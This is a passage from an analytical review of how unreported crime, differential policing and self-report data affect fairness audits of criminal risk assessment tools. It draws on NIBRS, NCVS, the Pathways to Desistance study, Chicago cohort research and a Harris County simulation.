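NIBRS provides only a weak test of this explanation. It records when police closed a case because the victim would not cooperate, and the share of such cases was about the same across racial groups. But police can close a case this way only after they have identified and located the offender, so a case stays open if nobody will name the attacker. Reporting rates also complicate the explanation, because crimes against Black people are generally more likely to reach the police, although people may call for help in an emergency and still refuse to testify later.

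Some of the variation may also come from differences in law and record-keeping. In some places, officers must make an arrest when they respond to violence between partners, which raises the arrest rate for simple assault. Some agencies may not report incidents that led to no arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are.

### Adding the crimes that nobody reported

NIBRS contains only crimes that the police know about. If victims report Black and white offenders at different rates, the racial gap in arrests per recorded crime will differ from the gap per crime committed. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) estimates the gap per crime committed by combining NIBRS data for 2006 to 2015 with NCVS interviews from 2003 to 2020.

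Nobody can match a survey answer to a police file, so the method relies on the characteristics of crimes. The researchers fit a logistic regression to 11,145 incidents from the survey to estimate π(*Z*), the chance that police hear about a crime with characteristics *Z*. These include the offence, injuries, weapons and region, as well as the age, sex and race of the victim and offender and their relationship to each other. The researchers then apply the model to about 3.3 million NIBRS incidents from the same 16 states.

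Each recorded incident stands for 1/π(*Z*) crimes. If victims report a certain type of assault 25% of the time, one such assault in the police files represents four in reality. With *A* equal to 1 for an arrest and 0 otherwise, the arrest rate for all crimes is

Σ*A*ᵢ ÷ Σ[1/π(*Z*ᵢ)],

where both sums run over the recorded incidents. Suppose the files contain two assaults, one of a type that victims report 25% of the time and one of a type they report 80% of the time, and police make an arrest for one of them. The arrest rate is 50% for recorded crimes but 1 ÷ (4 + 1.25), or 19%, for all crimes.

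The researchers adjust the regression for arrest in a similar way. Let *q*(*X*) be the chance that a crime with characteristics *X* leads to arrest, whether or not anyone reports it. They choose the coefficients that satisfy

Σ[*A*ᵢ − *q*(*X*ᵢ)/π(*Z*ᵢ)]*X*ᵢ = 0.

The fraction is the expected number of arrests, under the model, for all the crimes that incident *i* represents. Unreported crimes add no actual arrests, since police cannot arrest anyone for a crime they don't know about.

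The method corrects for differences between the two sources. For instance, victims knew the offender in about 60% of aggravated assaults in the NCVS and 85% in NIBRS. An older method that applied one reporting rate to each offence and race would not have corrected for this difference.

The method's main assumption is that crimes with the same listed characteristics are equally likely to be reported in the survey and in the 16 states, whichever local police agency covers them. This is doubtful, because other researchers have found that reporting varies between neighbourhoods, and the public survey data includes little information about location. If people in Memphis report fewer assaults than similar people in Nashville, the method will not detect the difference. It also assumes that police record every crime they hear about.

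The table gives the estimated arrest rates.

| Offence | Recorded crimes, white | Recorded crimes, Black | All crimes, white | All crimes, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 33% | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 56% | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 50% | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| Sex offences | 24% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| All four | 49% | 37% | 21% | 17% |

The rates for recorded crimes are lower than in the first study partly because most cases closed by exceptional means now count as having no arrest. The estimates for all crimes are imprecise, with standard errors of 7 points for white offenders and 5 for Black offenders across the four offences. For sex offences, the standard errors are around 20 points, so the 5% figures are very unreliable.

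Adding unreported crimes shrinks the overall gap in arrest rates from 12 points to 4, but mostly because it lowers both rates. Black offenders' chance of arrest rises only from 76% to 81% of white offenders' chance. The ratio changes little because the estimated reporting rates are close, at 48% for crimes by Black offenders and 44% for those by white offenders. Beck's figures for 2018 imply a much bigger difference in reporting, but they cover only one year and also include crimes with several offenders.

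After the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of the crime as well, the racial gaps were mostly small. White offenders' odds of arrest were 23% higher for robbery, but only 3% higher for aggravated assault and 1% higher for simple assault, and neither assault difference was statistically significant. A more flexible model of reporting gave similar results, as did an analysis that included crimes with several offenders, where robbery was again the only exception.

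For correcting a tool's training data, the unadjusted rates of 17% and 21% are more relevant than these small gaps. The gaps come from comparing similar crimes in the same state and in agencies of similar size, but the mix of crimes and places in a re-arrest file depends on who was released.

The follow-up also casts doubt on one of the first study's more specific findings. For assault, the first study linked being white to a higher chance of arrest mainly when the victim was white. In the follow-up, the link was close to zero for white victims and strong for Black ones. The change may come from the control variables, since the second model leaves out the share of an agency's offenders who are Black. White people who assault Black people may be more likely to do so in places where police make more arrests, and without that variable, the effect of place could appear as an effect of race. Whatever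 the cause, the pattern is too unstable to build into a correction.

### Why these records cannot correct a re-arrest file

An auditor can't use the average arrest rates alone to estimate how many people in each group reoffended without being caught. The estimate requires dividing the re-arrest rate by the share of reoffenders who are caught, and that share depends on how many crimes each person commits as well as on the chance of arrest for each crime. NIBRS has no offender identifiers, so ten robberies in the files could have been committed by ten people or by one.

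In the federal probation study, police arrested 9% of the Black group and 6% of the white group for a violent offence. Suppose the chances of arrest for each violent crime are 17% and 21% respectively, as in the follow-up, and each crime is independent of the others.

| Violent crimes per reoffender | Black reoffenders caught | White reoffenders caught | Implied reoffence rate, Black | Implied reoffence rate, white |
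|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 21% | 53% | 29% |
| Five | 61% | 69% | 15% | 9% |

The corrected gap could be 24 points or 6, depending on a number that cannot be estimated from NIBRS. It is also unrealistic to assume that everyone commits the same number of crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which most offenders commit a few crimes a year, while a small group commits more than 100, each with a low chance of arrest. Very active offenders may therefore be less likely to be caught for any one crime but more likely to be among the people a tool scores.

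The 16 states do not include Florida or Pennsylvania, so the studies provide no direct evidence about the states where COMPAS and Pennsylvania's tool were audited. Some agencies within the 16 states may also have reported only part of their data. The racial comparisons cover only violent crimes in which someone could describe the offender. This leaves out drug offences and most burglaries, although the general scores of COMPAS and PATTERN count arrests for both.

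Even with better coverage, police records could not identify every repeat offender, because police cannot record who committed a crime they never solved. Researchers can instead ask people how many crimes they have committed and compare the answers with their arrest records, but such surveys have mostly covered young people in a few places.

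## Asking people what they did: studies in Philadelphia, Phoenix and Chicago

A self-report survey asks people which crimes they have committed, whether or not the police found out. Researchers can compare the answers with the same people's arrest records to see who offended but wasn't arrested. Pathways to Desistance, one of the few American studies to do this with serious offenders, followed young people in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix.

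### How the Pathways study worked

*Pathways to Desistance* (Mulvey, Schubert and Piquero, 2014) describes the sample of 1,354 people, who were 14 to 17 years old when they committed the offence that brought them into the study. Nearly all of these offences were felonies. Researchers enrolled the participants between late 2000 and March 2003 and followed them with interviews for seven years, until they were about 23. To keep a mix of offences, the researchers limited drug offenders to 15% of the boys from juvenile court in each place.

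Researchers interviewed participants every six months for three years and then once a year, mostly at the participant's home or in the institution holding them. The interviewer read the questions aloud from a computer, and participants could type in their answers if anyone else was within earshot. Federal law kept the answers confidential. To discourage people from dropping out, researchers paid participants $50 for the first interview, rising to $150 for the later ones. Participants said whether they had done any of 24 things, and how often, from shoplifting and selling marijuana to armed robbery, rape and killing someone.

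The researchers also collected court files and FBI arrest records. For offences before age 18, they counted petitions to the juvenile court, so their count leaves out arrests that the police settled informally.

During the seven years, police re-arrested 74% of the sample on a new charge. Offending declined overall by both measures, and slightly under 10% of participants kept offending at a high rate. Some participants whose arrests dwindled told interviewers that they were still committing crimes. Researchers in the COMPAS and Pennsylvania studies had to guess how many hidden reoffenders like these there were.

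### Reported offences and recorded arrests

In *Criminal Careers of Serious Delinquents in Two Cities*, Brame, Fagan and colleagues (2004) compared the two sources for the year before the first interview, so their results describe conduct before the court case, not reoffending after it. They counted arrests that led to a court referral, except the arrest that brought the person into the study. The table shows seven of their ten groups.

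| Offences reported for the year | People | At least one arrest | Arrests per 100 reported offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 33% | – |
| 1–2 | 169 | 30% | 33 |
| 3–4 | 135 | 40% | 20 |
| 5–7 | 124 | 50% | 17 |
| 8–13 | 119 | 45% | 8 |
| 28–61 | 138 | 63% | 3 |
| 469 or more | 134 | 62% | 0.1 |

People who offended more were more likely to be arrested, but their chance of arrest rose far less than their offending. The most active group reported hundreds of times as many offences as people who reported one or two, but was only about twice as likely to be arrested. In the most active group, 38% had no other arrest that year.

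The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ converts an arrest probability per offence into one per person. If every offence carried a 33% chance of arrest, 98% of people with ten offences would have at least one arrest, but the actual figure for people with 8 to 13 offences was 45%. Correcting an audit with this formula, using one value of *p* for everyone in a group, will therefore probably overstate how many frequent offenders the police catch.

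Brame and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling arrest rate per offence. Frequent offenders may learn to avoid detection, or a police force may be able to make only so many arrests, however many offences people commit. Time in custody also limits arrests. The type of crime probably matters too. In a Seattle study they cite, 37% of self-reported offenders had a court referral, but only 3.4% of self-reported offences led to one. The most frequent offenders tended to commit drug offences, which rarely led to court.

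Another explanation is that some participants reported fewer crimes than they committed, which would make the rate of 33 arrests per 100 offences too high. In the first two rows of the table, people who reported one or two offences were no more likely to have an arrest than people who reported none. Some of those arrests may have been mistaken, or for older offences or ones not on the list of 24, but under-reporting must explain others.

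Self-reports and victim surveys also give different estimates of how often violence leads to arrest. Brame and colleagues cite an estimate by Elliott (1994) of 2 arrests for every 100 self-reported robberies, rapes and aggravated assaults. The national totals for 2025 imply about 19 arrests per 100 serious violent victimisations. The populations and years differ, and several offenders can each report the same crime. Young people may also count fights that a victim would not describe as an aggravated assault. Even so, the roughly tenfold difference is too large to treat the two kinds of survey as interchangeable measures of conduct.

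### Race in the Pathways data

Brame and colleagues measured how closely arrests followed reported offending in each racial group. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking people by reported offences gives the same order as ranking them by arrests, and 0 if people who report more offences tend to have neither more nor fewer arrests.

| Group | Both places | Philadelphia | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
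| Black | 0.23 (561 people) | 0.22 (502) | 0.35 (59) |
| White | 0.20 (271) | 0.23 (70) | 0.19 (201) |
| Hispanic | 0.22 (447) | 0.38 (104) | 0.17 (343) |

Overall, arrests were about equally informative for the three groups, and not very informative for any of them. The differences between groups look larger within each place, but the samples there are small. Phoenix had only 59 Black participants, so the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55.

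Two groups can have equal correlations but different probabilities of arrest. If the police had arrested every Black participant twice as often, the correlation for Black participants would be the same, because their ranking by number of arrests would not change. *Assessing the Race-Crime and Ethnicity-Crime Relationship* (Piquero and Brame, 2008) makes a more useful comparison, between the level of offending and the level of arrest. In the general population, arrest records consistently show more offending by Black people than by white people, and self-reports show a smaller gap, especially for less serious crime. Among the Pathways participants, Piquero and Brame found no consistent racial differences in either source. Over the seven years of follow-up, about the same share of each racial group had an official arrest.

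If reported conduct and arrests are both similar, the chance of arrest for a given amount of crime should be similar too. This counts against a large racial gap in the chance of arrest among young people already known to the courts, who are the kind of people risk tools score. But the limit on drug offenders kept out many of the people for whom a gap seems most likely. Everyone also entered the sample through a court. If police and prosecutors pursue Black teenagers for less serious conduct, the Black participants will include more people who offend only occasionally, which will lower the group's average offending. Offending could therefore be similar across groups in the sample even if police and prosecutors treated them unequally before they entered it.

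Race is also hard to separate from place. About 90% of the Black participants lived in Philadelphia, and about three-quarters of the white participants lived in the Phoenix area. Among boys in the year before the first interview, 50% in Philadelphia and 48% in Phoenix had another arrest, but the median number of reported offences was between 10 and 14 in Philadelphia and between 15 and 19 in Phoenix. A difference of this size could come from policing, conduct or the way people answered. As with Memphis and Nashville, pooling the two places would make it look like a racial difference.

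### Whether every group reports equally fully

Self-reports can replace arrests in a fairness audit only if each group leaves out about the same share of its crimes. The usual test is a record check, in which researchers see whether people with a known arrest admit to it. Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis, in *Measuring Delinquency* (1981), and Huizinga and Elliott, in a 1986 reassessment of a delinquency scale, are the standard references for the claim that Black male respondents leave out known arrests more often than white male respondents. If that is right, an audit based on self-reports would undercount Black reoffenders, and the tool's false positive rate for Black people would look too high, just as it does for a group whose reoffenders often escape arrest.

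Whether self-reports are equally valid across groups is still an open question. *The Self-Report of Offending Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Knight, Little and colleagues, 2004) quotes a review by Thornberry and Krohn that calls differential validity across groups perhaps the most important methodological issue with self-reports. In the Pathways data, participants' own accounts of their arrests over seven years agreed moderately well with official records, and the agreement was quite similar across racial groups. This counts against the older claim of differential validity for this sample, though someone who admits to an arrest already on file might still hide an unsolved robbery.

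Knight and colleagues scored 1,338 Pathways participants by how many of the 24 kinds of offence they said they had ever committed, then compared the score with 13 related measures, such as earlier court petitions, impulsivity and having delinquent friends. If a score means the same thing in two groups, people with the same number of petitions should have about the same score in both. The relationship between score and measure differed significantly between Hispanic and white boys for only 3 of the 13 measures, so the researchers consider comparisons between these groups meaningful. It differed between Black and white boys for 7, and the researchers reserve judgement on whether those groups can be compared.

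According to the fitted lines for court petitions, Black boys with two earlier petitions reported about 6.5 kinds of offence, the same as white boys with one, while white boys with two reported 7.3. Black boys may have left out more offences, or they may have answered just as honestly and the authorities took them to court for less. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and the second is the bias in official records that self-reports are supposed to reveal.

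Suppose that Black boys with one arrest report eight offences on average, and white boys with one arrest report ten. If both groups are honest, police arrest Black boys 25% more often per offence. If police treat both groups alike, Black boys leave out a fifth of their offences. Comparing the reports with arrest records can't show which explanation is right. The same ambiguity affects research that followed another sample into adulthood and found that ethnicity, sex and poverty were still related to a court charge after allowing for how often people said they offended.

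Almost everyone in Pathways had just come through court for a serious offence, yet 10.5% of boys in Philadelphia and 5.5% in Phoenix reported no offences for the previous year. The higher figure in Philadelphia, where the sample was mostly Black, could reflect more denial, which would fit the claim about under-reporting. It could also arise if Philadelphia's courts were slower, so that more of the original offences fell outside the twelve months the question covered.

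Some differences in the answers seem to reflect where the boys lived more than how honest they were. White boys were three times as likely as Black boys to report a burglary (54% against 18%), while Black boys were more likely to report having shot someone (15% against 10%). Knight and colleagues link the burglary gap to Phoenix, where burglary was more common, and the shooting gap to the availability of guns in Philadelphia. People trying to hide their crimes would probably not admit to a shooting more readily than to a burglary, so I doubt under-reporting alone explains this pattern.

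### Dropout, rare crimes and a missing audit

Pathways kept an unusually high share of its participants. Interviewers reached about 92% of them at each round in the first three years and 84% at the end of the seventh year, and 63% completed every interview. Only 46 people withdrew, but 38 of them were in Philadelphia, where the sample was mostly Black. Selection at the start was a bigger problem, because the study enrolled only 67% of the young people it tried to recruit. If those who refused were more active offenders, or trusted officials less, their absence could affect one group more than another.

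Custody also makes the answers harder to interpret, because between 28% and 52% of the interviews in each round took place in an institution, where people have fewer chances to commit crimes. An auditor who compares reported reoffending across groups has to allow for time spent locked up, especially if one group was locked up for longer.

Small samples make it difficult to study the crimes that worry judges most. A bulletin on race and serious juvenile offending from OJJDP, the Justice Department's office for juvenile justice, identifies sample size as the main limitation of self-report data. Few people in any survey have committed a rape or a murder, and those people have the strongest reason to deny it. The participants are also young. The data on them end at about age 23, whereas people in the federal probation study were typically about 39.

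No study published up to 2026 appears to have checked a risk score against self-reported reoffending separately by race. Neil and Zanger-Tishler describe a wider shortage of research, and Holloway, Irgens and colleagues (2024) write in *Youth recidivism* that few researchers have examined how young people's delinquent behaviour relates to self-reported and official legal contact.

Pathways has most of what such an audit needs. Researchers could build an ordinary risk score from the information available at the first interview, then calculate its error rates twice, once with new arrests as the outcome and once with reported offences. The estimates would be imprecise, though, because Philadelphia had only 72 white participants. If a quarter of them did not reoffend, the false positive rate for white people there would be based on 18 people, and if the measured rate were 40%, the true rate could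 be anywhere from 17% to 63%. Combining the two places would give larger groups but would again mix differences between races with differences between places. The audit would still be worth doing, because a gap in error rates as large as the one for COMPAS might show up in the combined sample, and researchers could see whether it shrank or grew when the outcome changed.

### Chicago: the same background, a different decade

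Research in Chicago shows that the probability of arrest can also differ between people born a few years apart. The Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods recruited children in the mid-1990s and recorded their family circumstances, self-control and surroundings. Researchers later obtained the children's Illinois arrest records up to 2020.

Arrest patterns differed greatly between cohorts born as little as ten years apart, and poverty, self-control, sex and race could not explain the difference. In most comparisons, year of birth predicted arrest in young adulthood better than those factors did. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) did not find that the difference between cohorts varied significantly by race or sex.

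In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects a risk tool. Using data on 1,057 people, they trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict an arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. One model used six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35 factors.

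They then drew a line relating each model's predictions to the actual arrest rates. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average. The slopes were 0.97 and 0.99 for the older cohort but 0.53 and 0.64 for the younger one, so the models overpredicted arrest in the younger cohort by 89% (1 divided by 0.53) and 56%.

An audit that measured only ranking accuracy could miss this, because the larger model's AUC fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. But the ranking itself had changed too. When Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger cohort, on average only 53% of the people in the old models' riskiest quarter were also in the new models' riskiest quarter. Some risk factors had changed in how strongly they predicted arrest. Having a single caregiver, for example, was a much stronger predictor in the younger cohort.

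Criminal justice tools rely heavily on prior arrests, which the first models left out. When the models included arrests at ages 17 and 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the overprediction fell to about 67% for the small model and 35% for the large one. Leaving out all drug arrests made almost no difference.

The small model overpredicted arrest in every racial group, by 67% to 122%. The groups are small, so some of that spread may be due to chance. Montana and colleagues conclude that the cohort effect is separate from racial bias. It could still mislead someone auditing a model for racial bias. A model that was well calibrated for each group in one decade can be wrong by different amounts for different groups in the next, and the auditor would then see a racial difference in calibration that was absent when the developers tested the model.

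These figures measure arrests, so they don't show whether the younger cohort behaved better or the police arrested fewer people for the same behaviour. According to Montana and colleagues, Neil and Sampson's earlier analysis of the Chicago data found that both mattered about equally. In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) points to wider changes, including changes in violence, lead exposure and policing strategies, and the growth of community organisations.

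New York City used a pretrial tool developed in 2003 until 2020, and Pennsylvania's courts began using theirs in 2020, although the Commission had built it from people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Updating tools more often would shorten these gaps, but retraining on recent arrests treats a change in policing as if it were a change in conduct. If changes in policing and conduct contributed equally to the 47% shortfall in arrests that the slope of 0.53 implies, each would have reduced arrests by about 27%, since 0.73 × 0.73 is about 0.53. Retraining would then lower the tool's scores by 47%, although offending had fallen by only about 27%. Arrest trends have since flattened or reversed, so the next error could be in the other direction.

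Montana and colleagues studied ordinary Chicago residents and say that researchers still need to test for the same effect among people in the justice system. For that group, past policing would also affect the prior arrests that risk tools use as inputs. In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026), Sampson argues that history is "baked into criminal records". Someone who was 20 in the late 1990s will tend to have more arrests on file than someone who was 20 in 2015 and did the same things. If both come before a judge today, a tool that counts prior arrests will rate the older person as the greater risk.

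## Harris County, Texas: adding the offences that led to no arrest

Surveys like Pathways follow too few people to test most risk tools. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) instead started with court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They added simulated offences to represent those that never led to an arrest, then checked whether Black and white people with the same total offending would get the same risk scores.

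Zilka and colleagues tested a tool's inputs, such as prior arrests. They compared scores with past conduct and used no follow-up data, whereas the COMPAS, Pennsylvania and federal audits compared scores with later arrests.

### From arrest records to simulated offending

The county file holds 3.1 million records from 1977 to April 2012. Zilka and colleagues used only those from 1992 onwards, because the earlier years have gaps. The file has an identifier for each person, so they could assemble each person's county record.

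They took arrest rates by age, sex and race from two national surveys. For drug offences and drink-driving, they used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, an annual federal survey in which people report their own drug use. The arrest rate for these offences is the share of people arrested among those who said they had committed the offence in the past year. For assault, robbery, sex offences and property crime, they used the NCVS, in which victims describe the offender and say whether the police arrested anyone.

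Dividing a group's arrests by its arrest rate gives an estimate of its offences. Let *A* be the group's arrests for one type of offence, *r* its arrest rate, and λ the share of the group's offences committed by people in the file. The number of offences to add is then

*U* = λ*A*/*r* − *A*.

In the main analysis λ is 1, which means that people with records committed every offence. A random draw then distributes the *U* offences within the group. Each person's chance of receiving one is proportional to

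*U*/*n* + ω*a*,

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *a* is the person's own arrests for that type of offence. A higher ω gives more of the offences to people with more arrests. The main analysis sets ω to 1 and looks back only ten years, so that a single arrest at 18 doesn't add offences to someone's record at 40.

The table works through an example for drug offences. All of its inputs are invented.

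| | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 100 | 100 |
| Drug arrests | 50 | 50 |
| Arrest rate | 10% | 5% |
| Estimated offences | 500 | 1,000 |
| Offences to add | 450 | 950 |
| Average total for a man with no drug arrests | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Average total for a man with one | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Average total for a man with four | 11.7 | 16.8 |

Adding the offences that led to no arrest gives a white man with one arrest about as many offences as a Black man with four. Matching people on total offending therefore tends to pair Black people with white people who have shorter arrest records, and a tool that relies on those records will score the Black person higher.

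### Four tools, two ways of matching

The study covers four scores. Two come from the Public Safety Assessment, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. The other two come from the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and a British tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. Zilka and colleagues recalculated all four from published formulas. They left out three of the Virginia tool's factors (outstanding warrants, time at the current address, and employment or childcare) because the county file doesn't include them. None of the tools uses race.

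From a random sample of 10,000 people, they matched Black and white people of the same sex and age band (18 to 29, or 30 and over) who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Then they repeated the matching with arrests and simulated offences counted together. The table shows how far Black people scored above matched white people, as a percentage of each tool's range of scores.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offending |
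|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The Public Safety Assessment's scores run from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a step. That is equivalent to scoring 36 of every 100 Black people one step higher than white people with the same simulated offending. For the Virginia tool, the gap is about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Whether these gaps change a judge's decision depends, as in Pennsylvania, on how many people are close to a cut-off.

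The gap grew most for men. On the score for any arrest, it rose by 8.3 points for men under 30 and 7.1 for older men, but by 3.8 for older women. The estimate for younger women was 1.7, with a margin of error of 2.1, so there may have been no increase.

The results for Hispanic people are unclear. They scored 0.3 to 1.2 points above non-Hispanic white people when the groups were matched on arrests, and 0.2 to 0.9 points above them when matched on simulated offending. Matching on simulated offending instead of arrests slightly increased the difference on the score for any arrest, hardly changed it on the violence score, and reduced it on the other two, although in the drug survey, Hispanic men were more likely than white men to be arrested for drugs and drink-driving.

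Zilka and colleagues put little weight on these results. The NCVS includes too few Hispanic offenders to give reliable arrest rates, so they used white people's rates for all offences except drugs and drink-driving. The people who compiled the county file had to guess from surnames who was Hispanic, in a county where about 40% of residents are. The estimates for Hispanic people also changed a lot when the researchers varied λ and ω.

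### Drug and drink-driving arrests

The gap for any arrest grew more than the gap for violent arrest, and Zilka and colleagues think drug and drink-driving offences are the likely reason. In an earlier version of the simulation, the arrest rate for these offences was about 2.5 times higher for Black men over 30 than for white men of the same age (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022, *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*).

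The most quoted figure on marijuana compares arrests per resident. NORML's *Racial Disparity in Marijuana Arrests* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that campaigns for legalisation, cites the American Civil Liberties Union's finding that Black people were 3.64 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possession. That ratio measures the difference in the probability that an offence leads to arrest only if Black and white people use marijuana equally often.

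Butcher, Robinson and colleagues (2022) removed that assumption in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*. They calculated an enforcement rate for each race in each county by dividing the possession and use incidents in police records by the number of days on which people in the drug survey said they had used marijuana. The rate was more than twice as high for Black people in 1,494 of 2,083 counties (72%), and more than five times as high in 734.

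Part of this gap seems to come from where and how people buy marijuana. Among male users aged 18 to 25 and above the poverty line, Black men bought on 10 days a month and white men on 7. Black men were also more likely to have bought in public (35% against 20%) and from a stranger (30% against 16%). Multiplying days by the public share gives roughly 3.5 public purchases a month for Black men and 1.4 for white men, a ratio of 2.5. When Butcher and colleagues used days of buying in public as the measure of offending, the share of counties where the enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people fell from 72% to 28%, and in 18% of counties the rate was at least a fifth lower for Black people.

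The right measure depends on which offence the auditor wants to count. Police catch Black users far more often per use of marijuana, but much of that difference disappears if the auditor counts purchases on the street instead.

The Harris County simulation cannot separate these possibilities because it calculates the drug arrest rate per person. Someone who smoked once in the past year counts the same as someone who smoked every day. If Black users buy more often and more publicly, their arrest rate per person will be higher even when each purchase carries the same risk of arrest.

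The survey also relies on people admitting to drug use. Black respondents may under-report it more than white respondents do, which would make their arrest rate look too high, but Butcher and colleagues think this effect is too small to explain the gap they found. A more serious problem for risk tools is that the survey leaves out people in prison and jail, whose drug use and arrests may follow a different pattern. It covers only the "civilian, noninstitutionalized population" aged 12 and over, according to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*.

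Drink-driving enforcement shows much the same pattern as marijuana enforcement. In 73% of the counties with data, the enforcement rate for drink-driving was more than twice as high for Black people. Butcher and colleagues could not tell whether police treat Black drivers differently or whether Black drivers' offences are easier to see.

### What legalisation has changed

The Harris County records end in April 2012, before any state's recreational marijuana law took effect, so legalisation cannot have influenced them. But it could make the results out of date for tools in use now, at least in states that have legalised marijuana.

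*Recreational Marijuana Laws and Racial Disparities* (Fone, Kumpas and Sabia, 2026) estimates that legalisation cut marijuana arrests by over 90% among Black adults and by 78% to 88% among white adults. *State recreational cannabis laws and racial disparities in the criminal legal system* (Meinhofer, Rubli and Cunningham) also concludes that legalisation narrowed the disparity without ending it. But in that paper's data, possession arrests fell by 62% for white people and only 51% for Black people, according to JBHE's *Changes to Cannabis Laws Have Not Reduced Racial Disparities in Arrests*.

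These percentages have different implications for the ratio. Suppose police had been making 300 possession arrests per 100,000 Black people and 100 per 100,000 white people. Falls of 51% and 62% would reduce those rates to 147 and 38. The difference would shrink from 200 to 109, but the ratio would rise from 3 to 3.9. Under the estimates by Fone and colleagues, both the difference and the ratio would fall.

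Other evidence suggests that the ratio has grown. Butcher and colleagues found that the enforcement ratio rose by about 4% a year between 2010 and 2019 in states that legalised, compared with about 2% elsewhere. They suggest that Black users may be more likely to do the things that remain illegal, such as smoking in public. In California, police were 6.4 times as likely to arrest Black people as white people for marijuana crimes in 2025, up from 5.2 times in 2024, according to California NORML's *Blacks and Latinos Disproportionately Arrested for Cannabis Crimes in California*.

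For a risk tool, the drop in marijuana arrests probably matters more than their racial ratio. When police make few marijuana arrests, those arrests can add little to anyone's record or to the re-arrest rate, even if they are unevenly distributed by race. But Fone and colleagues found no narrowing of the racial gap in arrests for other drugs, or for property and violent crime. Older marijuana convictions also still count as criminal history unless a state expunges them.

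Researchers could rerun the simulation with newer survey data, since SAMHSA (2026) released the 2025 results in July. But they would have to re-estimate the arrest rates, because the survey's methods changed and data from 2021 onwards cannot be combined with data from earlier years.

### Violent crime could pull the other way

Arrest rates for violence are much higher in police records than in the simulation. The 2022 version plots its rates for every offence on a scale that stops at about 30%, well below the rates Fogliato and colleagues found for recorded assaults. Most of this difference is to be expected, because the NCVS also covers unreported crimes.

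The difference in arrest rates between races affects the result more. In police records, robberies and aggravated assaults by white offenders are more likely to lead to arrest than those by Black offenders, even after researchers add estimates of unreported crime. With those estimates included, there is about one arrest for every six robberies by white offenders and every eleven by Black offenders. For aggravated assault, there is about one arrest for every three offences by white offenders and every four by Black offenders.

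If the simulation used these rates, it would add more violent offences to Black people's records than to those of white people with the same arrests. Matching on violent offending would then pair Black people with white people who have longer arrest records, so the racial gap in scores would shrink and might reverse. The score for violent arrest should be the most sensitive to this, because it gives points for violent convictions. But it also gives points for any earlier conviction and for pending charges, so drug arrests would still tend to widen the gap in that score.

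Zilka and colleagues reran the simulation with Black arrest rates two, three and five times higher, but never lower, because they wanted to illustrate the potential harm and a smaller disparity "would not increase harm". That is reasonable for a worst-case analysis, but it leaves out half of the plausible range for a study that aims to measure the size of a bias.

The police figures can't simply replace the survey figures, though, because they don't cover Texas and much of their racial gap comes from differences between places. The gap within Harris County could therefore be smaller. National drug arrest rates have the same weakness. Butcher and colleagues found that the enforcement ratio varies widely between counties and tends to be higher where Black people make up a smaller share of the population.

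Zilka and colleagues could use a property offence in the NCVS only when the victim knew something about the offender. Burglars who were seen are probably easier to catch than the rest, so the estimated arrest rate for property crime is likely to be too high, and the estimated number of missing offences too low.

### What the allocation rule decides

No public data can show how unseen offences are spread among people with records, so Zilka and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.3 and 1 and values of ω between 1 and 10. They also varied the time window, the arrest categories and the way they smoothed the arrest rates. The gap between Black and white people persisted throughout, and the researchers call the results strong evidence of a bias that arrest data alone cannot reveal.

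The tests are less reassuring than they look, because λ should be the share of offences committed by people in the file, and there is no reason for that share to be the same for both races. If police arrest white drug users less often, more of those users have no record, and people outside the file commit a larger share of the white offences. In the invented example, suppose people in the file committed 40% of the 500 Black offences and 20% of the 1,000 white ones. Both groups then have 200 offences, and the difference disappears.

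Zilka and colleagues recognise this effect and also ran the simulation with a separate λ for each group, which made the gap slightly smaller. But for drugs they estimated λ as the share of arrested people who had used drugs in the past year. The formula requires something closer to the reverse, the share of drug users who have been arrested. If 400 people have been arrested, 1,000 use drugs and 150 are in both groups, the first share is 37.5% and the second is 15%. So the simulation with estimated values doesn't establish how much the gap would shrink.

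The matching could also widen the gap without any difference in arrest rates. If the random draw ignored arrests completely, people with the same simulated offending would have unrelated arrest records, and comparing them would give the ordinary difference in scores between Black and white people in the file. That difference is likely to be large, because Black people in the file more often have repeated arrests. In the study's figures for property crime, 67% of Black men under 30 had repeated arrests, compared with 56% of Hispanic men and 52% of white men.

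The main analysis comes fairly close to that extreme for common offences. In the example, a white man with no drug arrests receives 9 simulated offences and a man with one drug arrest receives 10. The more random the simulated records are, the less the matching makes people's arrest histories comparable.

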